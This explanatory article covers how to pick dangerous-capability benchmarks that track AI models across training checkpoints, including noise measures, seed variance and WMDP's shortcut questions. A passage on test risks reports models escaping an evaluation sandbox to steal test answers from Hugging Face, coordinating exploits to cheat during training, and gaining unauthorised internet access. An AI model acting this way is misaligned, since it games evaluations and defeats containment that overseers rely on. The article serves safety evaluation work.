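# Choosing dangerous-capability benchmarks to track AI models during training

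## Why dangerous capabilities are tested during training

A dangerous-capability benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks meant to show whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, or cause it by itself. Most of the tasks concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or AI research that a model carries out without people. Developers run these tests before they release a model. Some also run them on versions saved during training, so that they have time to prepare if they see a dangerous ability growing. Tests for use during training are harder to choose because their scores need to change when the ability changes and otherwise stay stable, whereas one score per test may be enough at release.

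*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), considers a capability dangerous when it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm. Finding the mistake in a failing laboratory procedure might meet this definition, but an impressive skill such as writing elegant prose about viruses would not.

### Training, checkpoints and benchmarks

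A large language model is a file of numbers called weights, and training adjusts those numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the training program feeds the model a passage of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The program then shifts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. The model gains competence in chemistry and programming without anyone singling out those subjects, because that competence makes text about them easier to predict.

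In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to favour whatever earned high scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes using human and AI feedback in this way to produce a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Reinforcement learning can also raise raw ability, especially where a program can check the answer, as with code. CSIS counts this among the reasons cyber threats have materialised faster than biological ones.

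A checkpoint, which Anthropic calls a "snapshot", is a copy of the model's weights saved at some point during training. It is a complete model that anyone with the file can run, question and connect to tools. This makes it possible to test a model before training ends, but it also means that an unfinished model can already do damage.

Developers do have one number that they can follow all through pretraining without any benchmark of dangerous tasks: how well the model predicts text that they kept out of its training data. The usual form is log-perplexity, the average surprise per token,

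$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, measured on the company's own code: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. If the logarithm is the natural one, 0.99 means that the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 brings that down to 2.1.

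That change looks small, yet a model at about 0.76 began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. He stresses that nobody could have predicted this from the curve. He expects more new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. The measure therefore tracks general progress, but a developer cannot use it to tell whether the next step will bring better proofs or better cyberattacks.

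Perplexity also misses most of what happens after pretraining. Reasoning step by step before answering makes a model far more capable but, as OpenAI acknowledges, leaves its perplexity unchanged. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) pointed out that OpenAI's graph hardly moves between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A developer who watched only the pretraining curve in those years would have seen little of this progress. Developers therefore need benchmarks of specific abilities, and need to run them on checkpoints from post-training as well.

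### Why a test at release can come too late

Models can pose risks before they are released, so testing them only at release is too late. Developers now use unreleased models for their own coding and research. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI staff can give internal models access to the internet and to the company's Slack, code and infrastructure. Some testers also use helpful-only versions, which have not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* lists among the possible consequences that an employee could use such a version for a cyberattack, or that an outsider could steal the weights before release.

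The tests themselves also carry risk. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they obtained answers to the test. Transformer reports that the models were versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable, unreleased model. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, weeks before the break-in, models still in training accidentally received impossible tasks and used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI noticed after an outage, patched the holes and resumed training, but within days the models had rebuilt their channel for coordinating. IT之家 reports that on 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models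 for 11 days.

The incidents show that a test environment must be strong enough to contain the model inside it. OpenAI has drawn a similar lesson. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes having the company's strongest models try to break out of its research systems to test whether containment holds. A developer who learns a model's cyber ability only at release has to guess throughout training how strong the containment needs to be. The incidents don't prove that better benchmarks would have prevented them, since OpenAI was measuring cyber ability in July when the models got out.

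Some developers' own rules also give a reason to test during training. These rules set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a policy or law requires stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "Critical" level during development needs safeguards at that point, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. For cyberattacks, one way to reach that level is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had performed so well in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level. By 1 September it had run more evaluations, and in *Path to Astra* (2026) it judged that Astra was its first model to reach that level. A test at release would have come too late for OpenAI to apply the safeguards required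 during development.

### What a checkpoint score can settle

People may use a checkpoint's score to judge whether an ability is rising, whether it is near a capability threshold, or whether it is time for slower and more expensive tests. These questions are often confused, and a benchmark that helps answer one can be useless for another.

In a hypothetical test of 300 multiple-choice questions on laboratory biology, each with four options, guessing would score about 25%. A model scores 38%, 57% and 74% at checkpoints a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. Chance in which questions were chosen gives each score a standard error of about three percentage points, so the gains of 19 and 17 points are too large to be luck, and the model is clearly getting better at answering such questions.

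One of the thresholds in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 concerns whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A score of 74% doesn't directly show whether a model is near this threshold, because it measures the model alone rather than what those people can accomplish with it. The dangerous point might lie at 60% or at 95%, or the model might answer every question correctly and still be of little use to a beginner at a laboratory bench.

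A model that helps people write a laboratory protocol may not help them carry it out. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a trial in which 153 participants did the physical work, and AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed its several stages. That trial used models from mid-2025, so its null result is weak evidence about 2026 models. How much a model helps also depends on the user, since a state laboratory already has the equipment and skills that a novice lacks.

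Anthropic ran into the same problem with a real model. A model crosses one of the company's AI research thresholds if it could fully replace an entry-level researcher who works there remotely. Anthropic had set score levels on benchmark tasks below which it could rule this out, because a model that fails at short research tasks cannot do the whole job, though one that passes them may still be unable to do it. When Claude Opus 4.6 roughly reached those levels, Anthropic needed to know whether it had crossed the threshold, but the benchmarks could no longer help determine this.

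Anthropic therefore relied on judgement and surveyed 16 of its staff. None believed that the model could fully automate such a job with the tools and prompting available then or soon afterwards. Some thought it could with sufficiently powerful scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. On one automated test, the model performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. The opinions of 16 of the developer's own employees are weak evidence for such an important decision, and Anthropic itself describes these assessments as difficult and subjective.

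A benchmark can meet a much lower standard if a developer uses it only to decide when to run more expensive tests. These include uplift trials, in which people attempt a task with and without the model, and long sessions in which outside experts probe it. The developer needs only an alert level, a score below the one linked to the threshold, at which it stops relying on the benchmark to rule out danger. In the invented biology test, if models that scored under 50% had never been of real help in expert trials, 50% would be a defensible alert level, even though nobody knows what score corresponds to the threshold. The level should err on the low side, because missing a dangerous capability is worse than wasting money and experts' time on early trials. By similar reasoning, Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for a model that does not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely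 to change its view of the risk.

### What developers disclose about their checkpoints

Testing during training is widely accepted in principle. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do autonomously, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The report lists the timing of evaluations among the features these policies share, and gives testing before deployment, during training and after deployment as examples. There are fewer accounts of what a developer actually did with its checkpoints.

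Anthropic's account of testing Claude Opus 4.6 is among the more specific. The company tested several checkpoints that had gone through broad safety training, several helpful-only ones, and the final release candidate, and it ran the long autonomous tasks several times on each. Anthropic found that some checkpoints were stronger on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and others were stronger on cyber or autonomy tests, as it had with earlier Claude 4 models. It compiled the scores from all the checkpoints into its final assessment.

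Because training can shift ability from one domain to another, the final model may not be the most dangerous in every respect, and testing only the last checkpoint can miss what earlier ones could do. Taking the best score from any checkpoint reduces that risk, but the combined result describes no single model and tends to be too high, since the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. In July, Anthropic again described evaluating several checkpoints of Claude Opus 5 and considering the trend across them together with the release candidate. Unless otherwise noted, its reported results come from the final checkpoint with safeguards in place.

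OpenAI has given people access to unfinished models for years. Before it launched GPT-4o, more than 100 outside testers worked with checkpoints from different stages of training over several months, according to a company submission in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, says risk assessment "may take place throughout" a model's life, which permits testing during training but does not commit the company to it.

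OpenAI went further after the summer's incidents. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. In the research stage, however, OpenAI describes evaluating models to gain confidence in their alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended. A model that behaves as intended can still give a malicious user a working attack, so reviewing alignment does not replace measuring capability.

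Developers almost never publish a model's score on a dangerous-capability benchmark at each checkpoint during training. They report the final score or the highest one instead. Anthropic says that trends during training informed its decision on Claude Opus 4.6, but readers cannot judge a trend from the final score alone. A final score of 70% could follow a steady climb, a sudden jump after a long flat stretch, or a peak of 80% that fell with further training. Of these, only the steady climb would have given the developer much warning.

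Commercial secrecy partly explains why developers publish so little. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes even pretraining figures as trade secrets that laboratories typically guard, and OpenAI conceded that its perplexity numbers gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stood. Those numbers are the closest thing to a public curve from a leading developer, but they compare successive models rather than follow one model through its training, and they do not measure any specific dangerous ability.

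Outsiders may soon see more of OpenAI's training. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors who will work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can receive checkpoints, training data and source code as each assessment requires, and that METR will concentrate on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. However, their assignments concern alignment, monitoring and safeguards, and none includes publishing how a dangerous-capability score changed over training.

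## How to tell whether a benchmark can follow a training run

Because developers publish so few scores from the middle of training, anyone choosing a benchmark has to judge from other models, or from a developer's own earlier runs, whether it would show an ability growing in a new one. Six checks cover most of what can go wrong, and it makes sense to take them in this order:

1. The score leaves the floor, the range near zero or near chance, early enough to give a warning.
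2. It rises when the ability rises.
3. It varies little between neighbouring checkpoints.
4. The strongest models still leave room at the top.
5. The test costs little enough to repeat many times.
6. The tasks measure something tied to the feared harm.

The check for a link to harm comes last only because it requires expert judgment, while the others need only a table of scores and costs. A benchmark that fails this check is useless for tracking dangerous capabilities, even if it passes all the others.

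### The checks one by one

A simple way to check a benchmark's floor is to measure how much training a model needs before its score is clearly above chance. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (Fatimah, Corrêa et al., 2026) did this for ten Hindi benchmarks, using checkpoints of a small language model saved about every 10 billion tokens. It counted a score as clearly above chance once it was five percentage points higher. The model reached that margin at the first checkpoint on a fill-in-the-blank test and after 168 billion tokens on ARC, a set of school science questions. It never reached it on MMLU, which has exam-style questions in 57 subjects. On a dangerous-capability benchmark, the score has to start rising while the model is still well short of being dangerous, however many tokens that takes.

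The format of the questions sometimes decides whether a benchmark can follow a training run. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models of 7 billion parameters (weights) and gave them MMLU in two forms. When the models had to pick one of four lettered options, their average score after 210 billion tokens was 25.9%, where guessing would score 25%. When the researchers left the options out of the prompt and checked which answer text the model assigned the highest probability, the average on the same questions was 37.5%. The models evidently had some knowledge that they could not yet express by choosing a letter.

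To check that a score rises with ability, researchers usually compute a rank correlation, which compares the order of the checkpoints by age with their order by score. It is 1 if every later checkpoint scores higher than every earlier one, near 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if the scores fall throughout. This method uses age as a proxy for ability, which is reasonable in pretraining, but later training can shift ability from one domain to another, as with the checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6. If an ability really dips, a good benchmark should show the dip, but that would lower its rank correlation. It therefore helps to also check that the benchmark correctly ranks finished models when other evidence shows which are more capable.

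Some researchers check instead whether several models keep the same ranking on a benchmark from one checkpoint to the next. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), which describes a set of Finnish benchmarks, uses this check to choose tasks. *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (2025), the plan for a contest to design tests for early training, combines it with rank correlation and a measure of smoothness. A stable ranking helps someone choose between training recipes, but a developer with only one large run has no other models to compare it with.

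Variation in scores between neighbouring checkpoints is easy to underestimate. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on ARC Challenge, the harder part of ARC, ranged over 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model, when training had almost finished. A developer who compared just two of those checkpoints could have mistaken this variation for progress or decline.

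A benchmark needs enough room above current scores to measure further improvement during training. If today's best model scores 60%, the benchmark may have enough room for the next training run, but at 95% it probably doesn't. The relevant score is that of the strongest available model with good tools and prompting, because the new model will probably start near that level.

A developer may want to run the test dozens of times, so cost matters. Using fewer questions reduces the cost but can make the test unsuitable for tracking. Madaan and colleagues tried a published method that picks 100 representative questions from a benchmark. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, the standard deviation of scores across otherwise identical training runs rose from 0.21 points with the full set of about 10,000 questions to 2.06 with the 100. On GSM8K, a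 set of school mathematics problems, the rank correlation between score and training time fell from 0.74 to 0.32. The small sets still gave a fair estimate of a model's average score, particularly with the full version of the method, so they may be adequate for a single test at release.

A benchmark with more questions isn't always less noisy. Heineman and colleagues used a language model to generate a benchmark of about 30,000 questions and found it noisier than 300 questions sampled from ARC Easy. Most of the benchmarks they sampled improved steadily up to about a thousand questions, and some gained little after that.

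HellaSwag also shows why a benchmark's link to harm must be checked separately. In the training runs of Madaan and colleagues, its scores rose above the floor early, had a rank correlation of 0.99 and hardly varied between runs. Very few benchmarks follow pretraining better, but a developer could watch HellaSwag for months without learning whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

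### Signal and noise

How much 1.7 points of wobble matters depends on the size of the change you want to detect. It hardly matters on a benchmark where good and bad models differ by 40 points, but it hides most of the difference if they are only 3 points apart. Heineman and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, turned this comparison into a measure and tested it on 30 benchmarks. They report 375 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in the abstract and 465 models in total in the body of the paper.

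In pretraining, a developer often has to choose between two collections of training text because it cannot afford to train a large model on both. So it trains a small model on each, compares their benchmark scores, and uses the winning collection for the large model. This works only if large models trained on the two collections would rank in the same order. A benchmark's "decision accuracy" is the share of pairs of collections for which the small and large models rank the same way.

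For a group of models with final scores $m_1, m_2, \dots$ and mean score $\bar m$, the signal is the largest gap between any two of them, divided by the mean:

$$\text{signal}=\frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j-m_k|}{\bar m}.$$

The noise comes from a single model. If $c_1,\dots,c_n$ are the scores of its last $n$ checkpoints and $\bar c$ is their mean, the noise is their standard deviation divided by that mean:

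$$\text{noise}=\frac{1}{\bar c}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-\bar c)^2}.$$

The signal-to-noise ratio is signal divided by noise. Suppose five models score 40, 44, 47, 50 and 54, and the last checkpoints of the middle model scatter around 47 with a standard deviation of 1. The signal is 14/47, the noise is 1/47, and the ratio is 14. When the models' mean score and the checkpoints' mean score are about equal, as here, they cancel, and the ratio is the gap between the best and worst models divided by the standard deviation of the checkpoints' scores.

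To test whether this predicts anything useful, the team took models trained on 25 different collections of text, which gives 300 pairs to compare. They used small models of 60 to 750 million parameters to predict the order of models with about a billion parameters. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated much with decision accuracy, but their ratio did, with R = 0.791 across benchmarks. That is a strong correlation, but it leaves more than a third of the variation in decision accuracy unexplained.

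The team tried more than twenty measures of spread and defined signal as the one that correlated best with decision accuracy, which makes the result look a little better than it is. I doubt this matters much, since the standard deviation divided by the mean did almost as well. But the largest gap between models depends on only two of them, so one unusually bad model can make a benchmark look informative.

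Checkpoints from the end of one run show only one kind of randomness. A second run with different random starting weights, or with the same text in a different order, would also end at a slightly different score. The team therefore trained ten models that differed only in their starting weights and ten that differed only in the order of the text. Benchmarks that varied a lot between such runs also varied a lot between the late checkpoints of one run (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for text order). Variation between late checkpoints can therefore help identify noisy benchmarks without training extra models, though the two kinds of variation may differ in size.

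Five checkpoints give only a rough estimate of the noise, nearly always off by less than 100%. With 20 checkpoints, the estimate was within 20% of the reference value on 34 of 39 benchmarks and averages. That result is somewhat optimistic, because the reference value came from 30 checkpoints that included those 20.

The ratio belongs to a benchmark at a particular level of ability, and it can change a great deal as models improve. The team computed it for four sizes of its institute's OLMo 2 models, taking the signal from other developers' models that had used a similar amount of computing:

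| Benchmark | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 39.8 | 23.9 | 17.8 | 8.2 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 8.7 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| MMLU Pro (harder exam questions) | 16.3 | 17.4 | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| Minerva MATH 500 (competition mathematics) | 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

On SocialIQA, the noise hardly changed between the smallest and largest models, but the signal shrank to less than a quarter of its size because all the strong models scored about the same. On the mathematics test, by contrast, the smallest models solved so few problems that the noise was about as large as the differences between them, and the test became useful only at 7 billion parameters. A developer who chose benchmarks once, on a small model, would have kept SocialIQA and dropped the mathematics test.

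### Dropping noisy subtasks and averaging checkpoints

Many benchmarks combine subtasks, some much noisier than others. Heineman and colleagues ranked the subjects in MMLU by signal-to-noise ratio and found that the 16 with the highest ratios gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than the whole test. On their machine-written benchmark, using only the best six subtasks raised decision accuracy by 5 points. They appear to have picked the subtasks and measured the gain on the same family of models, so the gain on a new family might be smaller.

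They also suggest that a low ratio may point to badly made questions. An earlier audit had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in each of 20 MMLU subjects, out of 57, and ten of those were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. That is not far above the seven or so expected by chance, so the evidence is fairly weak.

For dangerous capabilities, I would be wary of filtering on the ratio alone. The questions closest to a real attack or weapon may be few, hard and noisy, so the filter would remove them first. It seems safer to use a low ratio as a reason to inspect a subtask, then repair it or report it separately.

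Averaging is easier to recommend. For both the small and large models, the team used the mean score of the last five checkpoints instead of the final checkpoint's score. Decision accuracy for the 30-task average rose from 68.9% to 71.3% when measured in bits-per-byte, which is how poorly a model predicts the text of the correct answer. Using bits-per-byte also raised the signal-to-noise ratio on most benchmarks. With ordinary scores such as accuracy, decision accuracy for the same average rose by 15 points. Single benchmarks gained less. In bits-per-byte, HellaSwag went from 92.4% to 94.0%, MMLU barely changed, and a few got slightly worse.

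The team also tested whether the order of two partly trained models matched their order at the end of training, which is closer to following a run. They compared the score from a single checkpoint with a running average that gives more weight to recent checkpoints. The running average predicted the final order better at almost every point in training.

An average over recent checkpoints lags behind the current score. If a score is climbing by 2 points per checkpoint, the mean of the last five is 4 points below the newest one. This lag is harmless when choosing training data, but a developer watching for a dangerous ability should look at the newest score as well as the average.

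All of this evidence comes from general benchmarks and from base models (pretrained only) with at most 32 billion parameters. The study included no dangerous-capability benchmarks and no frontier models in reinforcement learning. Dangerous-capability benchmarks may well be noisier, since one early mistake can decide the outcome of a long cyber task. The study also did not cover noise from changes in prompts and other test settings. I would use its definitions but not its numbers, because we can't infer from a ratio of 10 on a science quiz what ratio a cyber test needs.

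### Variation between training seeds

Before this, researchers measured noise mostly by repeating the training with a different seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights. If all other settings are the same, any difference between the final scores is due to chance.

Training the same model several times is expensive, so the ten models that Madaan and colleagues trained in 2024 are still useful. The runs differed only in their starting weights, and the team saved 21 checkpoints from each. The standard deviation between runs was 0.2 points on HellaSwag, 0.8 on ARC Challenge, 1.1 on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, and 2.2 on COPA, which has 100 questions about causes and effects.

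They report that this variation is generally well below the 95% confidence interval, the usual error bar for having tested a limited number of questions. But they compare one standard deviation between seeds with 1.96 standard errors. Comparing one standard deviation with one standard error gives mixed results. The variation between seeds is smaller than the standard error on HellaSwag (0.21 against 0.47), but larger on MMLU (0.57 against 0.37) and the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard (0.87 against 0.55).

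Newer work on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, points to larger effects. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when the same fine-tuning was repeated with different seeds, the results varied about twice as much as the usual error bar would suggest. The seed in that study also changed the order of the data, which Madaan and colleagues had kept fixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines tests of sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into more interpretable parts. When the researchers trained several similar variants with three seeds each, the seed changed which variant scored best on 25 of 34 measures. Three seeds are few, and similar variants can easily change rank, but training each variant only once would not have revealed that the ranking depended on the seed.

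No developer will train a frontier model ten times to measure how much its benchmark scores vary with the random seed. Not knowing this variation is tolerable within one run, because all the checkpoints share a seed and the noise that matters most is the fluctuation between them. It matters more when a developer compares a new model with its predecessor, or sets an alert level from one run and applies it to the next, because a difference of a point or two between runs may come entirely from the seed.

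### A high ratio for a flat score

"Signal-to-noise ratio" can refer to different measures, so a high ratio does not necessarily mean that a benchmark can follow a training run. Madaan and colleagues divided the mean score across their ten seeds by the standard deviation across those seeds, so their "signal" is the height of the score. MMLU with lettered options got a ratio of 52 although it had stayed at chance throughout training, while ARC Challenge, which had climbed steadily, got 46.

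*FineWeb2* (2025), a paper on preparing training text in many languages, uses a similar ratio, computed across four seeds at each training step and then averaged over the steps. It separately checks whether scores rise and whether they are clearly above chance. The ratio is therefore fairly unlikely to mislead, because it is used only to measure how closely the seeds agree.

Two papers from 2026 adapted the ratio to a single run, dividing the mean score over all the checkpoints by the standard deviation over those checkpoints. Fatimah and colleagues did this for their Hindi model, LilMoo. Corrêa, Sen and colleagues did it for Portuguese benchmarks in *Tucano 2 Cool*, using checkpoints of SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters.

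Dividing a benchmark's mean score by its standard deviation over a training run counts progress as noise. A score that climbs from 30 to 60 in even steps of 5 has no noise, but the climb spreads the scores out, so the ratio is only a little over 4. A score that stays around 90 throughout training, with a standard deviation of 1, has a ratio of 90 even though it tracks nothing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* also warns that part of the variance along a run is real improvement.

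Corrêa and colleagues also computed the rank correlation between score and training step, and their own results show how badly the two measures can disagree:

| Portuguese benchmark | Mean divided by standard deviation | Rank correlation with training step |
|---|---|---|
| ASSIN2 paraphrase (do two sentences mean the same?) | 29.0 | 0.27 |
| ASSIN2 entailment (does one sentence follow from another?) | 18.0 | 0.18 |
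| FAQUAD NLI (entailment) | 12.2 | 0.03 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 6.9 | 0.92 |
| BELEBELE (reading comprehension) | 4.8 | 0.95 |
| ENEM (Brazilian university entrance exam) | 4.5 | 0.88 |

Of these six benchmarks, the three with the highest ratios hardly follow training, while the three with the lowest follow it closely. Fortunately, the team did not choose by ratio alone. Its final selection leaves out the three with the highest ratios and keeps the three with the lowest in a "hard set" meant for later in training.

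Rank correlation ignores the size of the changes. A score that rose from 25.0% to 26.0% without ever falling would get a perfect 1, even though it had barely risen above chance. Fatimah and colleagues seem to have run into a similar problem. They kept MMLU and MILU, a test of knowledge about India, partly for their high rank correlations, although their model never scored even five points above chance on either. The same paper describes the MMLU scores as erratic. Rank correlation therefore needs to be paired with the check that scores are above chance, and with some measure of how large the rise is compared with the fluctuations.

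### Measuring the ratio within one run

The ratio of Heineman and colleagues compares many models, and a developer following one training run has only one. It can adapt the measure by putting the rise in the score over the run where they put the gap between models:

$$\text{ratio within a run}=\frac{\text{rise in the score over the run}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores around their trend}}.$$

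This is an adaptation of the published measure, and the correlation of 0.791 says nothing about how well it works.

In an invented example, the score on benchmark A rises by 30 points over a training run, with a scatter of 5 points around the trend, while the score on benchmark B rises by only 8 points, with a scatter of half a point. The ratio of rise to scatter is 6 for A and 16 for B, so B is better for following the run, although most people looking at the two curves would prefer A because it climbs so much further. The difference between two single checkpoints contains the noise of both, so its standard deviation is about 1.4 times the scatter. If we require a change of twice that standard deviation before believing it, the score must rise by about 14 points on A and 1.4 points on B. Over the whole run, we can therefore detect about two steps of progress on A and more than five on B.

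The scatter has to be measured around the trend, because a standard deviation taken around the mean counts steady improvement as noise, which is the problem with the ratio of mean to standard deviation. One option is to fit a smooth curve through the scores and take the standard deviation of the residuals. Another is a measure that Heineman and colleagues give in their appendix. They add up the absolute changes from each checkpoint to the next, subtract the net gain over the run, and divide by the number of checkpoints. A score that never falls gets zero, and every drop adds to the total. It also helps to measure the rise from the average of the first few checkpoints to the average of the last few, so that one unusual score at either end does not distort it.

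A high signal-to-noise ratio still does not show what caused a rise in score. Madaan and colleagues trained a model with 13 billion parameters, and its score on the lettered version of MMLU jumped at around 800 billion tokens. It had scored above chance on the version without letters long before that, so much of the jump probably came from learning to use the letters rather than the subjects. A jump like that on a biology test would have a high signal-to-noise ratio and could set off a false alarm.

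A developer also needs the ratio before the run begins, when it is choosing benchmarks. The best it can do is compute the ratio on saved checkpoints of its previous model from the same stage of training, then recompute it once the new run has produced enough checkpoints.

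## Benchmarks for biological and chemical weapons capability

Tests of biological and chemical weapons capability range from four-option multiple-choice questions about viruses to tasks on which a model works for up to a day with its own computer. Developers can use the short questions from early in pretraining, but these measure only what the model knows. The long tasks are closer to the work of making a weapon, but a model can't attempt them until it can follow instructions and use tools, which it learns late in training. A developer therefore needs several of these tests to cover a whole training run.

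### Why knowledge questions suit pretraining

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced WMDP, the best-known knowledge test. Its biology part has 1,273 questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. The questions are public, and experts wrote them to test knowledge that is relevant to biological weapons but harmless in itself.

Such questions suit pretraining because a tester can check which answer a base model assigns the highest probability, even though the model can't reliably hold a conversation or plan an experiment. This takes a few thousand short computations, few enough to repeat at every checkpoint. Models also seem to pick up most of this knowledge in pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that the base version of OLMo-2 7B scored 67.3% on the biology questions, and the version further trained to follow instructions scored 66.4%.

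The team mainly wanted to find out whether a developer can prevent a model from learning dangerous biology by removing text from its training data. The same experiment shows whether WMDP scores depend on what a model was trained on. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program searched every document for 6,178 technical terms. The strong filter removed any document containing at least two of them, about 8% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9% in the final part. The weak filter differed only in the final part, where a trained classifier checked the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones.

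The unfiltered model answered 52.8% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and the strongly filtered one answered 39.9%. On MMLU, the filtered model lost less than two points. The WMDP score therefore depends on having read the relevant material, not just on general ability. However, the filter's list of terms came from papers that included sources of the WMDP questions, so the filter probably removed much of the text behind those questions. It might lower scores less on a test of equally dangerous knowledge from other sources.

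### Shortcuts in WMDP

The filtered model scored 40%, although a model without the relevant knowledge should score about 25%. This is partly because many of the answers can be guessed from the options alone. Always picking the longest option scores 46%, and three larger models that saw the options without the questions scored between 50% and 55%. All three picked the right option for 405 of the questions, compared with about 20 expected from independent guessing.

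O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of WMDP-Bio. WMDP-Bio Robust drops those 405 questions and keeps the other 868. Verified Cloze leaves the answer options out of the prompt and compares the probabilities of the four answer texts, adjusted for length. It keeps 1,076 of the original 1,273 questions, excluding 197 that don't work in this format, such as those with "all of the above" as an option.

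| Model | All questions | The 405 shortcut questions | Robust | Verified Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

Dropping the shortcut questions would probably discard some measurement of real knowledge, because the strong filter lowered the score by 24 points on these questions but by less than 9 on the rest. Many of the options are complete statements, and a model that knows the field can sometimes spot the true one without seeing the question.

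Verified Cloze looks like the best version for pretraining. The unfiltered model scores 12 points higher on it than the strongly filtered one, nearly as large a gap as on the full test, and the filtered model scores at chance, as a model without the knowledge should. Verified Cloze also avoids the delay that Madaan and colleagues found with lettered options on MMLU.

These figures come from the end of training, but the team also released intermediate checkpoints for most of its models. A developer can score these checkpoints to see when accuracy on each version of WMDP rises above chance. The filtered runs are especially useful because they show how scores change over training when a model gets better at language and exam technique but learns little of the dangerous subject.

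A large training run passes this stage early. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 550 billion is about 2%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024, already scored 72% on the full biology test, 65% on Robust and 46% on Verified Cloze. In a frontier run, the full test may therefore stop showing much progress well before pretraining ends, while the cloze version should stay informative for longer.

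### What a knowledge score leaves out

A model with a low WMDP score may still be useful to an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions and gave the models each one with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models then did well, although they lacked the knowledge themselves. A model with web search could find such passages, so its WMDP score would understate what it can tell a user.

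Low scores after post-training can also be temporary. Circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material, lowered the multiple-choice scores, but further training on ordinary Wikipedia text soon reversed the drop. The filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered one even after 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the relevant science. If a score falls between two post-training checkpoints, the developer has to check whether the model lost the knowledge or only stopped showing it.

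*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models released over 41 months and found that hazardous knowledge rose within each of the four model families. It treats a model's score on four-option questions as an upper bound on what the model could recall without the options. This is reasonable for finished models, but not always for early checkpoints.

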